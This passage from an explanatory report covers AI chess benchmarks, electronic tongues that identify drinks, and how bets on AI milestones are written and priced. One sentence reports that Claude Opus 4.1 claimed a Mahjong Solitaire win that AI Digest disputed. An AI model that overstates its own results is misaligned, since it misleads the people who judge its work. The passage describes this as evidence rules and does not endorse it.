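5. If the combined explanation leads to better play than the old one, it joins the training data for the next version.

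The idea is that an explanation written after looking one move ahead is usually better than one written without looking. By training on the better explanation, the model learns to reach the same conclusion without looking ahead. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, but with numerical evaluations instead of prose.

Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven cycles. It dipped once, from 2539 to 2434, but a change that small could be chance. Each rating comes from 32 games, and Queen's final rating has a margin of error of about 160 points either way, by the formula Kolasani and colleagues use. That range includes the median Lichess ratings of grandmasters (2730) and of international masters, the next title down (2560). Queen is clearly stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro on this test, but the test does not show that it could match grandmasters, because all its opponents were programs.

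To find out what Leela contributed, the researchers replaced it with a written list of the pieces and their squares. The language model's rating fell to 514. They ran this test before the seven cycles, so the rating should be compared with 1782, not 2697. The paper marks the 514 with the same asterisk as the score of another small model, C1-4B, which lost all 32 of its games. A player who loses every game has no finite Elo rating, so 514 probably just means that the model never won or drew a game. Keeping Leela but skipping the training questions gave the same result.

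Queen is therefore mostly evidence about how to give a language model access to an expert program. Leela supplies much of the chess ability, but Queen doesn't simply copy its moves. In positions with at least five good moves, the two chose differently 53.8% of the time. Queen is weak on chess concepts and sometimes claims tactics that aren't on the board. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored Queen's explanations 2.76 out of 5 for using chess ideas correctly and its own 3.61. Queen does not play blind, since Leela receives the board position as a FEN string every time.

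### Understanding or memorised play?

A model can play a sensible opening without understanding the position, because the same openings appear in millions of published games. The Spectator's *LLM chess* reports that almost all the games in Google's 2025 exhibition between eight language models began with the Sicilian Defence, a very popular opening, and that serious errors appeared later. Most games ended in checkmate instead of disqualification, but *Deep Research Report*, a web page on AI and chess, describes how Kimi K2 lost all four of its games to o3 within eight moves because it could not find a legal move, even with four attempts per turn.

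Chess has around 10^47 possible positions, which largely prevents contamination in the middle of a game but not in the first ten moves. Liu and colleagues argue that it protects chess as a whole. Familiarity with game records can also help a model play surprisingly well. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that does no reasoning before it moves, is rated 1643 on ChessBenchLLM after 118 games. It ranks above o3 and level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out almost three years later.

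One remedy is to use positions that no player would normally reach. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 of them, each with a single best move. A program plays the first six moves on each side at random, and Stockfish plays the rest at a randomly chosen strength. The program then finds positions where Stockfish missed the only good move, and discards those where that move is an obvious capture. Models receive the FEN and may write up to a million tokens before they answer, so the puzzles test calculation more than board tracking.

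Five people each tried 20 puzzles:

| Player's rating | Correct | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 2035 | 75% | not given |
| 2000 (Chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 |
| 1700 | 47% (of 19) | 6.5 |

The best frontier model scored below 40% when the benchmark came out in December 2025. The human scores are only a rough comparison. A player rated 2035 matched one rated 2400, and a score of 75% on only 20 puzzles is compatible with a true rate from 53% to 89%. The people also had slightly harder puzzles than the models. According to Epoch AI, the average AI score is 5.4 percentage points lower on the puzzles given to people than on the full set.

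Testers can also change the rules. In atomic chess, an established variant, every capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece, and all adjacent pieces except pawns. A player can win by blowing up the enemy king. The pieces otherwise move as usual, so a model can play much as it would in ordinary chess until the first capture.

The short game above shows how this exposes memorised play. After 2. exd5 in atomic chess, both pawns vanish and d5 is empty, so Black can't make the standard reply of taking back with the queen. A model that writes "Qxd5" anyway is repeating a familiar sequence instead of applying the new rule to the board. The test works best blindfold, since a FEN would show that the pawns had gone. It isn't completely free of contamination, because people play atomic chess online and write about its openings, but there is far less of this material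 than there is for ordinary chess. ChessArena, LLM Chess and ChessBenchLLM all use the ordinary rules.

### The newest models

ChessBenchLLM has the most recent ratings. It includes Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, but not GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
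| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 2124 | 1845–2403 | 6 | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |

The intervals all overlap, so the order could change with more games. The progress since 2025 is much clearer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 345 on the same list, below the random player's 400, and made a legal move on its first attempt 92.8% of the time. The leaderboard's author expects the models to do worse against people than these ratings imply, because people are better at finding and exploiting a repeated weakness.

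ChessBenchLLM gives each model the FEN, a text drawing of the board, the list of moves so far and the model's own earlier reasoning, so none of these models played from the moves alone. Gemini 4 Carbon's legal-move rate of 99.8% shows that it can read a position reliably, but not that it could reconstruct one from the moves. It may well be able to, given how much o3 managed in 2025. The leaderboard's maintainers could test this by removing the FEN, the drawing and any earlier reasoning that describes the board from the prompt, then playing the same opponents again. The test would be inexpensive, since Gemini 4 Carbon's games cost about 35 cents each. Until someone runs it, a market on whether a language model will beat a top grandmaster has to specify whether the model may see the board, because the published ratings only measure play with the board shown.

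## Can a machine identify a drink by taste?

Machines can identify a drink from a short list of options, often with more than 90% accuracy. Some of these lists contain only three whiskies or five vintages of one spirit, and in some tests the machine had trained on liquid from the same bottle. Identifying a drink without such a list is much harder, and none of these results shows that a machine can do it.

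A chess position can be given to a language model as a line of text, but a drink first has to be turned into numbers. An electronic tongue does this. *Electrochemical Sensors as a Tool for Taste Perception in Pharmaceutical Products* gives the standard definition, from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, of an electronic tongue as a set of sensors, each of which responds to many substances, combined with a program that finds patterns in their signals. A correct answer may therefore be due more to the sensors than to the program, or the reverse.

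### How an electronic tongue works

Many electronic tongues measure electric current. Drinks contain ions, which are electrically charged atoms or molecules, such as the sodium in salt. Scientific American's *A Sensitive Electronic Tongue Can Taste When Juice Starts to Go Bad* describes a design in which the liquid touches a thin conducting sheet. The ions change the current through the sheet by an amount that depends on the liquid's composition and the applied voltage. Measuring the current at many voltages produces a curve that differs from drink to drink.

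*Molecular-Level Identification of Liquor Vintage via an Intelligent Electronic Tongue* (Bi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a device from Hefei, China, that told apart five vintages of one brand of baijiu, a Chinese distilled spirit. The device dips six electrodes, each made of a different metal, into about 7 millilitres of liquor and applies 42 voltage pulses to each. It records the current 40 times per pulse, so each measurement consists of 6 × 42 × 40 = 10,080 numbers.

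A program then reduces the curve to features, which are numbers that summarise it. Bi and colleagues used the area under part of the curve after each pulse, along with the highest and lowest values. A classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, then uses the features to pick a label such as "2018". A neural network can instead learn its own features from the whole curve during training.

The device can identify a drink without identifying the substances in it. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that their signals mostly reflect how well the liquor and the electrode surfaces conduct electricity, rather than the reactions of particular substances. In Communications of the ACM, Alasdair Clark, a biomedical engineer at the University of Glasgow, compared this to the way people can tell whisky from water without knowing the chemicals in either. Clark's team built an artificial tongue from tiny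 gold receptors that change color in different liquids. It distinguished Glenfiddich, Glen Marnoch and Laphroaig with 99% accuracy.

### What the sensors miss

An electronic tongue's main limitation is that it doesn't detect smell, which supplies much of what people call flavor. The human tongue detects a few broad categories, such as sweet, sour and bitter, while the nose has about 400 types of receptor. Two soft drinks with the same sugar and acid but different fruit flavorings could therefore taste quite different to a person and produce almost identical readings on a sensor that responds mainly to ions.

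Engineers also build electronic noses, which sample the vapor above a liquid. That vapor is especially informative for wine and beer, according to *Smart Chemical Sensors for Monitoring and Detection of Spoilage*, so researchers have studied electronic noses extensively for these drinks. But smell is harder to record than an image, because nobody has found a set of primary odors like the red, green and blue from which a camera can build any picture.

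An electronic tongue can also respond to substances that people don't notice. *Comparative assessment of Riesling wine fault development by the electronic tongue* (Potter, Warren and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which a device detected a compound that gives wine a "horsey" flavor at concentrations too low for people to perceive. This can give a winemaker an early warning, but it also means that the machine can distinguish two drinks that taste the same to people.

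### The Penn State result

A team led by Penn State University built the best-known recent electronic tongue and published its results in *Nature* in October 2024. *A matter of taste* (WennersHerron, 2024), the university's own account, describes a sensor made of graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) and connected to a neural network. The sensor had no coating to make it respond to a particular chemical. The researchers tested watered-down milk, several sodas, coffee blends, and fruit juices at different stages of freshness. Each identification took about a minute.

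The researchers first gave the network 20 features they had chosen themselves, all describing how the liquid affected the sensor's electrical properties. It was right more than 80% of the time. When they gave it the raw sensor data and let it find its own features, accuracy rose to more than 95%. They then used Shapley additive explanations, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each part of the data contributed to an answer, and found that the network weighed many parts together. According to Scientific American, the human-chosen features were vulnerable to differences between sensors, while the network found features that varied less.

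Neither account gives the number of samples the team tested or specifies whether the test and training samples came from the same cartons and bottles. The 95% figure is hard to interpret without this information. A network trained on samples from a particular bottle of soda may have learned to recognise that bottle instead of the brand. The number of options also matters, because a guess is more likely to be right with two sodas than with five.

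### Testing on new bottles

The baijiu study shows why the choice of test samples matters. Bi and colleagues took all 100 samples of each vintage from a single bottle. They trained the classifier on 80% of the samples and tested it on the rest, so every test sample came from a bottle also used in training. Their best network labelled 94 of the 100 test samples correctly.

This shows that the device can tell five bottles apart, but not that it can recognise a vintage. Bottles can differ for reasons unrelated to age, such as how well the cap seals. Repeating the experiment with five bottles of the same vintage, labelled with made-up years, could test this. If the network still scored about 94%, the original result would be no evidence that it had learned anything about aging. A buyer who wants to detect counterfeits, one of the uses that Bi and colleagues propose, needs a device that works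 on a bottle it has never sampled.

A coffee study measured how much difference this can make. In *Portable electrochemical sensing coupled with machine learning*, Gu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the proportions of Arabica and the cheaper Robusta in a blend. Their sensor measured caffeine, sugars and two other kinds of compound, and a separate meter measured how dark the roast was. When they split the samples randomly into training and test sets, the typical error was 5.0 percentage points. The error rose to 6.8 points when they held out every mixture of a particular Arabica and Robusta for testing and trained on the other pairs.

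The second test used a group of networks instead of one. A group usually predicts better than a single network, so this change probably doesn't explain the larger error. R², the share of variation in the blends that the predictions account for, fell from 0.980 to 0.912.

The device still performed well on unfamiliar pairs, and 87% of its predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true proportion. Human tasters typically notice Robusta only when it makes up more than 35% of the blend, according to earlier research that Gu and colleagues cite. But the device is not accurate enough to catch a seller who adds 5% Robusta to coffee labelled as pure Arabica.

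### Telling Scotch from American whiskey

*Odor prediction of whiskies based on their molecular composition* (Singh, Schicker and colleagues, December 2024) tested a program on whiskies that were absent from its training data, but no machine tasted any whisky. The study used data on nine Scotch and seven American whiskies. Eleven experienced panellists smelled each whisky and rated up to five descriptions from a list of 17. The rest of the data came from gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture into its compounds and identifies them.

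The researchers trained the program on 15 whiskies and had it classify the remaining one, repeating this until each whisky had been tested once. The program got 15 of the 16 right using the panel's five strongest descriptions and all 16 using the list of molecules. A caramel smell pointed to American whiskey, while apple, solvent and phenolic smells pointed to Scotch.

This is a small test with only two possible answers. Always answering "Scotch" would have got nine of the 16 whiskies right. A perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 81%, by the same formula that gives the intervals for game win rates. The researchers also tried several versions of the program, and another got only 13 right from the descriptions. They warn that the molecules that separated these whiskies, such as the menthol found only in the American ones, may not separate whiskies in general.

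Singh and colleagues also had programs predict which five descriptions the panel as a whole would rate highest for each whisky. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong descriptions and missing ones and has a maximum of 1. A neural network using the molecules' structures scored 0.71, while the average panellist scored 0.35 when compared with the rest of the panel.

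A rule that gave the same five common descriptions for every whisky scored 0.52, also well above the average panellist, because people disagree a lot about how to describe a smell. Outscoring the experts therefore doesn't mean that the network had a better sense of smell. Its lead over the fixed rule is better evidence that it had learned something about individual whiskies.

### A comparison with human tasters

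Potter and colleagues, at Washington State University and the US Department of Agriculture, directly compared an electronic tongue with people. They added one of four microbes that spoil wine to bottles of Riesling, then tested the wine every week for 42 days. The electronic tongue, which had seven sensors, detected a difference from untreated wine on day 7. The human panel first detected a significant change on day 35.

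However, the 13 panellists could only smell the wine, not taste it, because the microbes came from a laboratory that was not food-grade. The electronic tongue responds mainly to dissolved substances, which people perceive mostly in the mouth. The machine and the panel therefore responded to different properties of the wine, and Potter and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

The machine and the panel also had to meet different standards. The researchers credited the machine with detecting a difference when its software gave a separation score of at least 80%, and the panel when its average smell ratings were statistically different. The difference the panel found on day 35 was slight. In wine with one of the microbes, the average rating for a buttery smell had risen from 0 to 0.21 on a scale up to 3.

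The machine could not distinguish between the weekly samples of sealed wine containing *Acetobacter aceti*, a bacterium that makes vinegar. The bacterium needs oxygen, so the sealed wine may have changed little from week to week.

Machines also detected changes sooner than people in other comparisons, though not always by four weeks. In an earlier study of Merlot, an electronic tongue detected spoilage on day 21 and the panel on day 28. *Early Oxidation Detection in White Wine by Electronic Tongue* reports that a device separated stored white wine from fresh wine from week 8, while people noticed a stronger vinegar smell in week 16.

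The electronic tongue could show that a wine had changed, but not which compounds were responsible. Carolyn Ross, one of the Washington State researchers, suggests using it to check many wines and sending a few to human tasters. She points out in BeverageDaily's *Could AI take the place of winemakers and brewers?* that people's senses tire, so someone assessing 100 red wines will probably be less sensitive by the fiftieth.

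### From a short list to any drink

The devices that identify drinks all perform closed-set identification, meaning they choose among the options they were trained on. A classifier trained on five colas will label tomato juice as one of those colas. Kiana Aran, an engineer who co-founded a graphene biosensor company, found the Penn State data very convincing, but she told Scientific American that this type of sensor is limited to predefined chemical profiles, such as particular brands or ranges of freshness.

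Hypertaste is an electronic tongue from IBM that clips to the edge of a glass. When it tests a liquid it has never encountered, it reports the most similar class in its database and a confidence score, according to Communications of the ACM. It could distinguish mineral waters from different regions with up to 97% accuracy, but it would give an unfamiliar mineral water the name of a familiar one. The program could reply "none of these" when its confidence was low, but testers would have to check this with unfamiliar drinks, because a classifier can be confident and wrong.

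Open identification, or naming anything that might be in the cup, would require far more examples. A machine could instead describe the drink and reason from the description. If it detected sugar, acid and quinine, the bitter substance in tonic water, it could narrow the answer to a few drinks without having sampled any of them. Clark expects that a tongue trained on thousands of samples could identify characteristics of new liquids.

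Even a person cannot name a drink they have never heard of, so an open test needs a fair standard for correct answers. "Cola", "Coca-Cola" and "Coca-Cola from a glass bottle" could all be correct for the same cup, and anyone writing a bet on tasting would have to decide in advance which to accept.

### Sensors that drift or differ

Two graphene sensors can give different readings for the same drink, and one sensor's readings can change with temperature, humidity or age. Potter and colleagues measured the same brand of white wine, Carlo Rossi Rhine, in every session to account for changes in the instrument. Gu and colleagues used disposable sensor chips and compared 15 of them from three production batches.

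The Penn State team relied on its network to handle the variation between sensors. Saptarshi Das, who led the work, said that the sensors need not be identical because the network can process all the information together. The most direct test would be to train the network on data from some sensors and test it on data from a sensor it has never used.

Newer sensors may also be more stable. *High‐Performance and Reversible Bitter Taste Sensing Using Aptamer‐Functionalized Graphene Channel* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graphene sensor for quinine that kept about 95% of its original response after 290 days in storage. Responses from three such sensors differed by about 3% on average. These are good results, but storage is gentler on a sensor than daily use in sugary drinks.

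Drift can also make a poor device look good. Suppose a team measures all its cola on Monday and all its lemonade on Tuesday, and the sensor's readings rise slightly overnight. The classifier could then score 100% by learning which day each sample came from. Measuring the drinks in random order prevents this, and testing on a later day shows whether the classifier still works after the sensor has drifted further.

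### A fair test

The simplest fair test is the triangle test, in which a taster receives three cups, two of them containing the same drink, and has to pick the odd one out. A machine can take the test without knowing the name of any drink, by measuring all three cups and picking the one whose readings are furthest from the other two.

A guess is right one time in three. The chance of getting at least 7 out of 10 by guessing is

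P = Σ C(10, k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(10 − k), for k = 7 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k rounds are correct. This comes to 1,161/59,049, or about 2%. As with game runs, the organisers have to fix the number of rounds beforehand and report every attempt.

Ten rounds are too few to test a good machine fairly. A machine that picks the right cup 70% of the time would score at least 7 out of 10 in only 65% of tests. With 30 rounds and a pass mark of 16, the same machine would pass 98% of the time, and a guesser would still pass about 2% of the time.

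The two matching cups should come from different bottles of the same product, so that the machine can't pass by detecting differences between bottles. All three cups should have the same temperature and amount of fizz, and the odd cup's position should be random. Kim and colleagues left their fizzy drinks under a pierced cover for a few days to let the gas escape. That is a reasonable way to protect a sensor, but human tasters in the same test should then get flat drinks too.

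A second part could test whether the machine can name drinks. The organisers would publish a list of 20 drinks and let the machine train on them. They would then buy two new bottles of each and add 20 unlisted drinks. For every cup, the machine would have to give a name from the list or answer "none of these".

| Part of the test | Size | Pass mark | Average score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
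| Pick the odd cup | 30 rounds | 16 | 10 |
| Name a listed drink | 40 cups | 32 | about 2 |
| Reject an unlisted drink | 20 cups | 16 | about 1 |

The machine would have to pass both naming tasks, because a program that always answered "none of these" would correctly reject every unlisted drink. Even a score of 32 out of 40 has a 95% interval of 65% to 90%, so the test would show that the machine can name these drinks, but only roughly how reliably.

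The organisers should run half of the cups through a second sensor on another day to check for drift. They could also give the same cups to people who had practised on the same list, once normally and once with their noses clipped. The results with clipped noses would be the better comparison for a machine that cannot smell.

### The sensor or the AI?

Bi and colleagues kept the sensor the same and changed the program, much as ARC Prize kept the model and changed the harness. From the same electrical signals, one standard classifier identified 78% of the test samples, another 91% and the neural network 94%. The last two differ by only three samples out of 100, and that gap could easily be chance, but the weakest program clearly failed to use some of the information the sensor had collected. The jump in accuracy at Penn State also came from changing how the program used the data.

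Kim and colleagues changed the sensor instead. They measured cola, orange juice, Gatorade, tonic water and bitter lemon with plain graphene and with four coated versions, and analysed the results with the same simple statistical method. Plain graphene separated the drinks poorly, while readings from each coated sensor formed distinct groups. The coating for quinine was a short strand of DNA that changes shape when it binds to quinine. The sensor with this coating barely responded to caffeine, which is also bitter, so it detects quinine rather than bitterness in general.

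Penn State's sensor had no such coating, yet its network could distinguish sodas. A good program can apparently make up for a less selective sensor, although the two teams used different devices and drinks. But no program can distinguish two drinks that produce the same sensor readings.

Wine experts and scientists disagree about how far combining laboratory instruments with AI could go. Benjamin Lewin, who holds the wine trade's Master of Wine qualification, argues that a machine could replace the wine critic. Lewin (2026) concedes in *Wine-tasting* that chatbots cannot smell or taste, but laboratory instruments can measure acidity, sugar, alcohol and aroma compounds better than any person. He proposes training an AI system on those measurements and critics' published tasting notes so that it could write a note for a new wine.

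Lewin also points out that human judges are inconsistent. In one well-known test, judges gave completely different assessments of the same wine when it appeared three times among others. This is a good reason not to rely on a single critic, but it also weakens the plan, because notes by inconsistent critics are poor training data. Averaging many notes would help if the critics' errors were mostly random.

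The objections come from researchers who use these methods. Ross argues that an electronic tongue cannot reproduce the way people combine aroma, taste and mouthfeel, which includes the burn of alcohol. She expects AI models to predict human responses from many kinds of measurement, but not to replace human tasters.

Kevin Verstrepen, a beer researcher in Belgium, likewise doubts that AI will soon replace brewers or consumer tests. But his team's own work gives Lewin some support. The researchers measured hundreds of aroma compounds in beers and had 15 trained people rate the beers on 50 criteria. One model learned to predict how much people would like a beer. A commercial Belgian ale scored better in blind tastings after the team added aromas that the model recommended.

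Identifying a drink from a short list requires much less ability than Lewin's critic would need. Bi and colleagues ran their network on an ordinary office computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, so success at this task is weak evidence of what frontier models can do. Open identification, with no list to choose from, could be more informative, because a model might have to reason from a few measurements to a drink it had never sampled. Testers could give the same readings to a frontier model and to a simple program that looks up the closest match in a database. If the frontier model named many more of the unfamiliar drinks, the difference would be due to the AI, since both used the same sensor.

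## How is a bet on a milestone written and priced?

A complete bet on a milestone specifies the eligible systems, the task, the permitted help, the threshold for success, the number of attempts, the evidence, the deadline, the judge and the stakes. The stakes set the price. For example, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage has risked $20,000 to win $2,000 on AI progress by the end of 2027, so he needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

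### The parts of a bet

A bet's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether it resolves yes or no. They have to exclude results that fit the wording but not what the bettors intended. The table shows what can go wrong when a bet omits each part of the criteria.

| Part | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Eligible systems | Stockfish wins a chess bet that the bettors meant for language models |
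| Task | One side accepts the Hall of Fame as the end of *Pokémon Red*, and the other wants every creature caught |
| Permitted help | A route-finder and a story guide do most of the work, as they did for Jev |
| Threshold | A win at the easiest level of *Slay the Spire 2* passes for mastery |
| Number of attempts | A system that wins 2% of its runs claims the prize with its one victory |
| Evidence | The bettors have only the developer's word |
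| Deadline | The side betting against the feat can never collect |
| Judge | Both sides declare victory |
| Stakes | Either side can exaggerate at no cost |

The evidence used to settle a bet has to include more than the system's own report. AI Digest's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes a 2025 contest in which Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to have won a game of Mahjong Solitaire. AI Digest looked more closely and disputed the claim.

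A bet on a contest against a person also needs a rule about that person's effort. Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess*, for instance, requires the grandmaster to be trying to win.

### From stakes to a probability

Suppose a bettor risks L dollars to win W dollars and has a probability p of winning. The bettor breaks even when the expected gain, pW, equals the expected loss, (1 − p)L. That happens when

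p = L/(L + W)

Brundage is betting against the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), they list ten tasks. If AI can perform at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore breaks even if the probability of AI reaching eight tasks is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%.

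Readers can infer more from these odds about Brundage's beliefs than about Marcus's. Brundage should accept them only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%, while Marcus needs only to think that Brundage's chance is lower than that. Someone who gave Brundage an 85% chance should still take Marcus's side, because the average gain would be 0.15 × $20,000 − 0.85 × $2,000 = $1,300. So the two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

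The same formula works for long shots. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt bet $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus (a different Marcus) that the market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt breaks even if the probability of a crash is 5/30, or about 17%. Both can expect to gain if Remmelt's own estimate is above 17% and Marcus's is below it.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). At that probability, he would lose about $16,000 on average. Models have improved so much since then that this forecast is a poor guide to his chances now.

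Brundage and Marcus have each promised to donate their full stakes even if they win, in that case to a charity of their own choice. Brundage will therefore give away $20,000 either way, and the bet decides only who picks the charity. If both would have donated anyway, Brundage's break-even probability is still 91%, since he risks control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000. But losing will hurt him less if he likes the charity Marcus picks, so the bet is weaker evidence of his confidence than an ordinary bet of the same size.

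### The ten tasks

The tasks, in shortened form, are to:

1. watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot and the jokes, and answer questions about it
2. read a new novel and answer questions about it, including things that the text only implies
3. write engaging obituaries and short biographies without inventing facts
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
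5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
7. write Pulitzer-caliber books, with little or no human involvement
8. write Oscar-caliber screenplays, on the same condition
9. make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, on the same condition
10. convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

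Marcus and Brundage expect ordinary adults to be able to do four of the ten tasks and human experts to be able to do two more. They consider the other four the limit of what the most capable people can do. Even if AI manages all of the first six, Brundage still needs two of the last four to win. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, each would need about an 89% chance of success to give him a 91% chance of at least eight successes. The tasks are neither equally hard nor independent, but the calculation shows how confident he has to be about the hardest ones.

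Marcus had earlier drafted a $100,000 bet with a similar structure in response to Elon Musk's claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In that bet, AI had to meet three of five conditions (Marcus, 2022). The new bet leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because progress in robot hardware is hard to predict.

Phrases such as "Oscar-caliber" have no agreed test, so the bet relies on a panel of judges whom both men accept. The panel may consult anyone and take months to decide. A task counts even if no system has done it, as long as one could with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This protects Brundage if no company chooses to try a task, but the judges may have to rule on a system that nobody has built.

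The bet doesn't require one system to do every task, but it rules out ten completely separate ones. Otherwise, Brundage could win with a collection of specialized systems that together proved little about general ability. The bet allows some tailoring to each task, because people also need preparation before they write a screenplay.

The two men made the mathematical task more precise after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The AI would have to convert all the proofs in 20 papers from different areas. This threshold is strict, because a system with a 95% chance on each paper would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time.

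The video-game task remains much vaguer because its wording doesn't specify how many games "almost any" covers or who chooses them. Brundage could point to GPT-6 Astra, which learned the hidden puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 for far less than the cost limit. Marcus could reply that those games are small, and that Claude Fable 5 got stuck near the start of *Pokémon Crystal*. Lumine 2 made hours of progress in games it had never encountered, but the judges might consider it too specialised. Brundage probably has the better case already, though a panel could reasonably ask for a wider range of full-length games.

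The bet is undecided and has about a year to run. Haberler's *New York Üniversitesi profesörü Gary Marcus, 2027'de AGI'ye ulaşılamayacağını söyledi* (2026), a Turkish news report from 7 December, quotes Marcus predicting that nobody will achieve AGI in 2027. His prediction was not about the bet's ten tasks, so he could be right about AGI and still lose.

### The Gambonanza challenge

A prize is simpler than a bet because only one side puts up money. A programmer who blogs as vjeux has offered $10,000 for an AI system that finishes the game *Gambonanza* on its own and without prior knowledge of it. An entrant who expects to spend $500 should try if the chance of winning is above 5%. The offer doesn't show how likely vjeux thinks success is, since vjeux wants someone to succeed.

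*Gambonanza* came out in May 2026, according to Netto's Game Room's *Chess Roguelike 'Gambonanza' is Now Available on PC and Mobile* (2026). It resembles chess on a tiny board, but the player has to capture every enemy piece, not just the king. According to GamingonPhone, the game has more than 150 "gambits", upgrades that the player can combine. vjeux finished it in about two hours on a first, casual attempt. Turns have no time limit, so a slow model is at no disadvantage.

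The AI may only read the pixels on the screen and use the mouse. This prevents it from reading the game's memory, as some Pokémon harnesses do, to find the position of every piece, or from changing the memory to give itself a win. Once the game starts, no human may help. The rule doesn't cover help from other AI systems, and vjeux asks entrants to submit the conversations of any subagents, so a second model could help the first.

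Entrants can prepare programs and prompts in advance as long as these contain no game-specific logic. The AI can search the internet, but not for advice on *Gambonanza*. These rules exclude a guide like the one Jev used. They also exclude notes from earlier attempts, which can help a great deal. Lopes's *Codex beats ChipWits* describes an agent that at first could do nothing in a game and later cleared it easily using a few files of tips it had kept. An agent could write such notes while playing *Gambonanza*, but it couldn't start with them.

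A general-purpose harness can still be effective. Faisal reports that the makers of The Duck, a winning entry in an ARC-AGI-3 contest, kept its harness generic and attributed its gains to better base models and using images. But The Duck could also read the board as text, which the pixel rule would forbid. A chess program might be the hardest case to judge. vjeux allows the AI to look up how to build one, but a program that handled tiny boards and unusual pieces would start to look game-specific.

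The game must run only once, and the attempt fails if the game exits. This rule stops an entrant from closing the game after a mistake and reloading an earlier position. The rule doesn't clearly stop the AI from losing and starting again within the same session, or an entrant from making 50 separate attempts and submitting the best. A win would therefore be weak evidence that the AI can win reliably, whereas vjeux thinks a good human player can win every time.

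vjeux can switch to a similar game if *Gambonanza*'s rules and strategies enter models' training data. This is a sensible precaution against contamination, but it creates a risk for entrants, who could spend weeks on a harness only for vjeux to change the game. An announced substitute, or a promise of a month's notice, would reduce that risk.

To claim the prize, an entrant must send a screenshot of the win screen, the entire conversation, a record of the winning run, and all the code and prompts. A screenshot alone would be easy to fake, and the full conversation lets vjeux check for forbidden help. But vjeux is both the only judge and the person who pays, so entrants have to trust that the decision will be fair.

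The challenge has no deadline, so it can never fail, and anyone who wants to forecast it has to add a date. vjeux does caution that the money may not be available many years from now. The challenge page lists no winner, and the prize appears to be unclaimed.

That may change soon. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reports that a bot several times beat the hardest difficulty of *Balatro*, a card game with similar random runs. The bot had Python tools for calculation, which vjeux would accept only if they were general or the AI had written them. *Balatro* is also much better known, so the model probably started with some knowledge of it.

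### One chess player against many models

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and traders read the price as the event's probability. If a contract pays $1 and costs 21 cents, a buyer breaks even on average when the event has a 21% chance. Manifold is a site where people trade such contracts for play money.

In Manifold's *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?*, a player with a FIDE rating of about 1900 plays new language models as they come out, and each model has its own contract. The player has White and gives the model the list of moves and the current position in FEN notation on every turn, so the market doesn't test blindfold play. A model loses if it uses outside tools or attempts three illegal moves. If the player thinks a model's position is hopeless, a friend checks it and can end the game.

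In April 2026, before either model came out, the price was 27% for Gemini 4 and 20% for GPT-6. A draw pays half, so these prices aren't quite the chances of a win. For example, a 20% chance of a win and a 14% chance of a draw would justify a price of 27%.

Other contracts cover any model announced before a given year and pay only for a win. The price was 21% for models announced before 2027, 46% before 2028, 78% before 2029 and 79% before 2030. Taken literally, these prices mean the 2028 models would have a 59% chance of producing a winner if every earlier model failed. If the 2028 models failed too, the 2029 models would have only a 5% chance. Probably nobody believes that, so the later prices probably reflect a lack of interested traders.

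These contracts also become easier to win as more models play. If 15 models each had a 10% chance of winning a single game, at least one would win 79% of the time. A bet on a match of ten games against one named model would be a better measure of how well that model plays.

The player appears to have bought contracts against the models, judging by labels on the comments announcing the results. The player may have bought them after the games ended, but with real money at stake, the same person should not play the games, judge the results and bet on them.

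### A public offer and its author's regret

Some bets are public challenges to anyone who disagrees. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 because they thought others were exaggerating how soon AI would transform the world. They listed seven events and would win if no more than one happened by the deadline. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives most of the list, including a score above 90% on MATH (a benchmark of competition problems), a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that can unload a dishwasher without breaking anything.

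Two people accepted. One bet $500 against $500 on the period to the start of 2026, and the other bet $1,500 against $500 on the period to the start of 2030. Barnett thought he would probably lose the longer bet, but he and Besiroglu were risking $500 to win $1,500, so they needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

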